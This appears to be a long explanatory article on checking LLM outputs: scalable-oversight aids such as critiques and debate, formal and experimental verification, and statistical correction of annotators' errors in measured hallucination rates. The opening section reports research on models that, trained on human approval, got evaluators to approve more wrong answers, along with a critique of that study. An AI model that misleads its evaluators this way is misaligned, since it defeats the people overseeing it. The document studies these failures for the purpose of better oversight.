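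| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They were not simply trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

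The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at a normal pace. The readers had a time limit, but the people who supplied the correct answers did not. The experiment on stories therefore shows how readers can be persuaded when they don't have time to read the source, and it gives little evidence about claims that people lack the knowledge to judge.

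In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable for the model being trained. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could only reward answers that sounded right. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but not correct. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off.

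The critics then repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full stories and other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had not improved it. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model therefore mattered as well as the missing text.

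Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, although their paper doesn't mention it. The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes, since they approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs even before this training.

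### Critiques, debate and smaller steps

Researchers have proposed several ways to help people judge work that they could not judge alone. In the simplest, a model writes a critique pointing out possible faults, and the person decides whether they are real. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who read such critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by people 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with the model reported fewer of these than the model did alone and found about as many real bugs.

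In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person chooses between them. This should help the person choose correctly if false arguments are easier to expose than to defend. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. However, the debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. In a debate about the hummingbird's tail, the judge would have no comparably reliable evidence unless someone had published the anatomy.

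Wen and colleagues point out that most trials of such aids have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, and name the study by Saunders as an exception.

In a more recent trial, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*DeepFact*, 2026) had AI systems write long reports on research questions. Specialists then judged claims from reports in areas where they had published as first authors. Each chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The test set has 15 reports, so there were probably only five specialists. The researchers hid 143 claims with known labels among the rest. They had planted errors in 120 of these and checked that the other 23 were supported.

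Working alone, the specialists labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84%. If the score depended only on whether they called a claim supported or unsupported, the specialists must have accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors. The true number is probably nearer 56, because 33 assumes that they rejected every sound claim.

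The specialists next saw the verdict and reasons of an AI agent that had searched the literature, and decided whether to change their labels. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist right at first | 64 stayed right | 19 stayed right, 4 became wrong |
| Specialist wrong at first | 32 became right, 8 stayed wrong | 16 stayed wrong |

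The agent's own verdicts were right on 104 claims (73%). The specialists' revised labels were right on 115 (80%), which was better than either the specialists or the agent had done alone. But the agent's help also introduced errors. In 4 of the 23 cases where the specialist was right and the agent wrong, the specialist gave up a correct label. The specialists also corrected none of the 16 claims on which both were wrong.

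Two more rounds with stronger agents brought the specialists to 90.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that specialists are much more reliable when they review an agent's case than when they label independently. The figures support this, but no comparison group reviewed the reports a second time without an agent, so part of the improvement could have come from the extra time. The planted errors also included invented references and misattributed citations, which software with a search engine is well suited to finding.

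Another approach is to split a difficult claim into steps. One question that Zhai and colleagues repaired concerns a cluster of three protein molecules and three fat molecules, with a total mass of 101,553 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). The answer identifies the fat as cardiolipin. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that if each protein weighs 32,350 daltons, each fat molecule weighs 1,501. A careful non-specialist could look up whether cardiolipin has about that mass. But only someone who knows the field can say whether the cluster might have a different composition with the same total mass.

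Splitting a claim into steps therefore reduces the work that needs a specialist but does not eliminate it. It also gives annotators more chances to make a mistake, since one misjudged step can make the verdict on the whole claim wrong.

### Proofs, programs and experiments

Some claims can be tested without relying on a reader to understand and judge the argument. In mathematics, researchers can write a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved.

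The reader still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the chatbot's answer. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A formal statement that uses this subtraction can look like a familiar claim but mean something else. Checking one statement is usually much easier than checking a long proof, but it still takes some expertise.

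Running a program is a quicker test, and Findeis and colleagues nearly doubled an automatic annotator's accuracy on code by letting it do so. But running a program only checks the inputs that someone tries. If a faulty program fails on 5% of inputs, three randomly chosen tests will expose it 14% of the time, and 34 tests will expose it 83% of the time. Wen and colleagues used programming problems that came with an average of 34 tests. Their evaluators wrote only a few, and some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of them. A program that works on simple inputs is harder to catch than this calculation suggests, because people tend to write simple tests.

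The test also has to match the claim. For the question about speculative decoding, a proof would confirm that two identical models always agree in theory, but running them on a graphics chip could show occasional disagreements. Both results would be correct, so an annotator would have to decide which one the question was about.

Laboratory tests extend the same idea to the physical world. To check a model's claim that a protein it has designed will attach to a certain virus, a laboratory can make the protein, mix it with the virus and measure whether it binds more strongly than a control. This can settle a claim that the literature doesn't address, which the agents in *DeepFact* could not do. It would also be the best way to check the exam questions that rest on contributors' unpublished experiments. However, laboratory tests are expensive and slow, and their results may support narrower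 conclusions than people want. Binding in a test tube doesn't show that a protein will help a patient, and a failure to bind may only mean that the protein was made badly.

| Claim | Test | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Proof assistant | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
| A program works | Running it | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
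| A protein binds to a target | Experiment | Whether the conditions fit the claim |

Most claims in an ordinary chatbot answer fall outside this table. Checking a date or a quotation requires a reliable record, and if the records conflict or no longer exist, computation cannot replace them. The translation of a damaged inscription depends on the judgment of the few people who read the language. A clinical trial can show that a drug helps patients on average, but not that it cured a particular person who might have recovered anyway. Forecasts cannot be checked until the predicted date arrives.

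Claims about what would have happened are even harder to check. In November 1911, French newspapers reported that Curie was having an affair with the physicist Paul Langevin, days before the announcement of her second Nobel Prize. A chatbot might write that an earlier report would have lost her the prize. Historians can read the committee members' letters and argue about how likely that is, but they can't test it.

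## How labelling errors change a measured hallucination rate

Annotators often leave a claim unmarked if they cannot judge it. Missing an error this way lowers the measured hallucination rate, as does overlooking a wrong date. False alarms, where annotators mark a correct claim as an error, raise the rate. A simple formula can correct for both missed errors and false alarms.

### The correction formula

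Let *p* be the true share of claims that are wrong, *r* the annotators' recall and *f* their false alarm rate. Annotators mark a share *r* of the wrong claims and a share *f* of the correct ones, so the measured rate *q* is

$$q = pr + (1-p)f$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). A screening test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common the disease is.

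Suppose that *r* is 0.21 and *f* is 0.01:

| True error rate | Measured rate | Share of marked claims that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 53% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 70% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 84% |

A model with a true rate of 10% makes twice as many errors as one with a rate of 5%, but it seems to make only 1.5 times as many. This example only illustrates the formula, since its recall is the figure Cecil and Freedman found for individual annotators but its false alarm rate is invented. Their published precision implies a false alarm rate of about 2%, which would give the two models measured rates of about 3% and 4%.

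When errors are rare, the measured rate is too high because annotators have so many correct claims that they could mark as errors by mistake. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when *p* equals *f*/(*f* + 1 − *r*), here 1.25%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same crossing point for LLM judges. Below that point, real improvements barely show in the measured rate. If a developer halved a model's true error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only from 1.2% to 1.1%.

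The correction depends on accurate estimates of *r* and *f*. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier study of the test had found a recall of 94% and one false alarm among 32 uninfected women. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no infections to about 10%. Roughly four fifths of the variance comes from the earlier study having only 32 uninfected women. Hallucination researchers have the same problem when errors are rare, and need to check many correct claims to estimate *f* well.

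The corrected rate can be impossible. If annotators mark 0.8% of claims and *f* is assumed to be 1%, the corrected rate is −1%. Either the measured rate is unusually low by chance or the assumed *f* is wrong for these annotators and texts. If *r* equals *f*, the annotators mark wrong and correct claims at the same rate, and no formula can recover the error rate from their marks.

### Combining several annotators

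Suppose three annotators with the same recall and false alarm rate label every claim, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Recall | False alarm rate | Measured rate if 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 21% | 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Majority vote | 11% | 0.03% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Any mark counts | 51% | 3% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Any mark, then a perfect review | 51% | 0% | 2.5% | 5.1% |

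Majority vote gives rates far below the truth, but it removes nearly all the false alarms, so the second model correctly appears to hallucinate about twice as often as the first. This makes it better for comparing models than for estimating a rate. Counting a claim as an error if any annotator marked it gives almost the right rate for the first model, but only by accident, since more than half of the marked claims are correct. Reviewing each marked claim removes these false alarms and still catches more errors than majority vote.

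Annotators tend to miss the same errors, partly because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides labelling error into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and temporary influences such as fatigue. Adding annotators averages out individual tendencies and temporary influences, but not the errors caused by difficult items.

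Suppose each annotator finds 40% of the easy errors and 2% of the hard ones, and half the errors are of each kind. Average recall is still 21%. But counting an error if any of three annotators marks it now finds 42% of the errors instead of 51%, while majority vote finds 18% instead of 11%. Because the same errors are easy for everyone, annotators' marks overlap more, which helps majority vote and hurts the rule that counts any mark.

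Cecil and Freedman's data show a mild correlation between annotators' mistakes. Two annotators of the same section both marked an error in 2.4% of comparisons. If they had made mistakes independently, at the rates implied by the medical experts' labels, the figure would have been about 1.8%.

Researchers have measured this dependence more thoroughly for LLM judges. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about as much as

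$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, researchers used 21 combinations of model and prompt with an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. But as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, such a panel can never be worth more than 1/ρ votes, or 2.8 in this case, however many judges join it.

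Item difficulty may not explain all the correlation between errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a way to test this by simulating judges who vote independently on equally difficult items, then comparing the accuracy of their majority vote with that of the real panel. A similar test on human annotators would show how many of their shared mistakes have other causes.

### When model rankings survive

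If *r* and *f* are the same for every model, and *r* is larger than *f*, the expected measured rates rank the models correctly, but the differences between them shrink. With the values above, a gap of 5 percentage points becomes a gap of 1 point, which is easier to miss by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 5% and 10%, researchers would need about 430 claims per model with perfect labels and about 3,800 with these annotators.

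Majority voting also makes rankings less stable when models have similar scores. *STABLEVAL* (2026) shows that dropping one annotator can reverse a label that depended on a single vote, and a few reversed labels can change the ranking.

Annotation can rank two models in the wrong order if annotators find one model's errors harder to see. Suppose model A writes more fluently than model B and gets 10% of its claims wrong, while B gets 5% wrong. If annotators find only 10% of A's errors but 21% of B's, and wrongly mark 1% of each model's correct claims as errors, they will measure 1.9% for A and 2.0% for B. A then looks slightly better despite having twice the error rate. This may be realistic, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers underestimated errors more when the text sounded assertive, though nobody seems to have measured recall separately for more and less fluent models.

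The rate of false alarms can also differ between models. Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 2%, but one mentions so many obscure facts that annotators wrongly mark 2% of its correct claims as errors, compared with 1% for the other model. The measured rates are then 2.4% and 1.4%.

Applying the same correction to both models does not help, and can make the mistake look more certain. In an example from Fiedler's (2026) *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The LLM judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with an *r* − *f* of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

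| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same *r* and *f* for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate *r* and *f* for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the error worse because it divides by *r* − *f*, which magnifies any mismatch between the models. Separate corrections removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting *r* − *f* for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a corrected comparison. That would have given a clear warning here. On mathematics questions, however, where the two models were practically tied, the difference in *r* − *f* was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with an interval that excluded zero.

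### Noisy labels in TRIVIA+

Labelling errors also distort the scores of hallucination detectors. Chen and colleagues studied this with TRIVIA+, the benchmark they built with their trained annotators and presented at the 2026 ACL conference. It has 3,224 answers from three models, and 35% of the answers are unfaithful to their source material.

For about a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then used the Dawid and Skene method to identify and drop several weak annotators. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each item in the rest of the data. Each answer received the strictest majority label given to any of its sentences. Fleiss's kappa was 0.46 on items with three independent labels.

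The researchers also made four sets of deliberately worse labels. For one, a language model labelled the answers. For another, they imitated a poorly trained annotator by using one annotator's dissenting labels, adding those of more annotators as needed. For a third, they imitated poor quality control by replacing final labels with randomly chosen dissenting ones. For the last, they flipped labels at random. They report that 15% of the labels in every set were wrong, but also that the language model's labels were only 74.9% accurate.

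The table shows the apparent accuracy of four detectors on each set of test labels. SelfCheckGPT compares several answers to the same question, and the fine-tuned detector is a small model trained on the clean labels.

| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | LLM judge | LLM judge with examples | Fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| From a language model | 74.7% | not tested | 93.0% | 68.5% |
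| Dissenting annotators | 71.0% | 72.4% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Dissenting labels | 69.2% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Random flips | 57.8% | 66.4% | 65.6% | 60.5% |

When scored against the language model's labels, the judge given examples appeared to be 93% accurate, up from 74%. A similar judge had made those labels, and the judge being tested had not improved.

Random flips had the opposite effect. If a detector is right on a share *a* of items and a share *e* of the labels are flipped, its measured accuracy will be *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. For the LLM judge this gives 67%, close to the 66.4% in the table. SelfCheckGPT fell further, from first place to last, perhaps because the researchers reset its threshold for the best F1 on each set of labels.

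Noise in the training labels did less damage, lowering the fine-tuned detector's F1 from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The paper's introduction describes noise that depends on the item as the harmful kind, but its results section reports no significant difference between that noise and random flips. The published scores support the results section, since random flips gave the lowest F1 of the four sets, though also the highest accuracy.

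The clean labels probably contain many errors too. Individual annotators were about 77% accurate. If three of them chose between two labels and made independent mistakes, the majority label would be wrong about 13% of the time, nearly as often as the labels in the deliberately noisy sets. Dropping weak annotators and collecting extra labels should have lowered that rate, but nobody knows by how much.

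### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Projects can often research a few claims thoroughly but not all of them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small, carefully checked sample with many unchecked labels, which can come from a language model or from hurried annotators.

Let *c* be the cheap label for a claim and *y* the checked label, with 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. There are *N* claims with only cheap labels and *n* claims with both. The estimated error rate is

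$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j-y_j)$$

The first term is the rate according to the cheap labels. The second is the amount by which they overstate the rate in the checked sample, and it is negative if they understate it. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{c-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_c}{N}}$$

where the σ² terms are the variances of *c* − *y* and of *c*. Survey statisticians have long used this formula for a mean, which they call the difference estimator.

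Suppose annotators mark 3% of 10,000 claims as false. Fact-checkers research another 1,000 claims, chosen at random from the same model's answers, and find 100 errors. The annotators had marked 21 of these errors and 9 of the 900 correct claims as false, a total of 30, or 3% of the sample. They understated the error rate in the sample by 7 percentage points. Adding 7 points to the 3% measured on the 10,000 claims gives a corrected rate of 10%.

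The checked sample alone also gives 10%, with a margin of ±1.86 percentage points. Whether the cheap labels narrow that margin depends on their quality. The table compares three labellers under the Rogan-Gladen formula, prediction-powered inference, and its refinement *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), which gives the cheap labels less weight when they are less informative. The second labeller roughly matches GPT-5's results in Cecil and Freedman's study, and the third is invented.

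| Recall and false alarm rate of the cheap labels | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% and 1% | ±5.22 | ±1.82 | ±1.75 |
| 71% and 5% | ±2.55 | ±1.80 | ±1.50 |
| 90% and 2% | ±1.34 | ±1.20 | ±1.09 |

Ten thousand labels from annotators who miss four out of five errors add almost no precision here. Using them in the Rogan-Gladen estimate is worse than ignoring them, because that estimate uses the checked sample only to estimate *r* and *f*, not the error rate, which the sample also measures directly. With the best labeller, PPI++ is as precise as checking about 2,900 claims.

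The Rogan-Gladen formula works better than prediction-powered inference when the checked claims have a different error rate from the rest. Suppose researchers reuse their 1,000 checked claims for a new model with a true hallucination rate of 5%, and annotators mark 2% of its claims. Prediction-powered inference would add the 7-point correction from the old model and give 9%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct rate, (2% − 1%)/0.20 = 5%. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason. But the result is correct only if annotators find the new model's errors as easily as the old one's, and they don't if the new model is more fluent. Checking a fresh random sample for each model takes more work but avoids both problems.

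The checked sample also has to be random. The sections that Cecil and Freedman sent to adjudicators were not a random sample, because they chose sections that showed signs of an error. Neither method can correct for errors that the checkers miss. If the fact-checkers found only 80 of the 100 errors, the corrected rate would be about 8%, and the confidence interval would not account for the missed errors.

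### What to report

A reader needs *r*, *f*, their uncertainty and the source of the check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, is a good example. It reports that an automatic judge recognised 61 of 70 pairs of similar review comments and correctly rejected 91 of 94 other pairs. The researchers carried the uncertainty in both figures into the corrected rates, and they state that none of the checked pairs consisted of two human comments.

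The raw counts matter because three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. If such a judge found 5% of pairs similar, the true rate could be close to 5% or close to zero.

For the example with fact-checkers, a sufficient report could be this short:

Annotators marked 3.0% of 10,000 claims from a model as wrong. Two fact-checkers researched a further random sample of 1,000 claims from the same model and found 100 errors. Annotators had marked 21 of these errors (recall 21%, 95% interval 14% to 30%) and 9 of the 900 correct claims (false alarm rate 1.0%, interval 0.5% to 1.9%). The corrected error rate is 10.0% (interval 8.2% to 11.8%).

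Comparing models requires the annotators' recall and false alarm rate for each one. If a report gives only the measured hallucination rate, readers can try a range of plausible values for both, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. If the measured rate is 3%, recall is between 20% and 80%, and the false alarm rate is at most 2%, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 15%.
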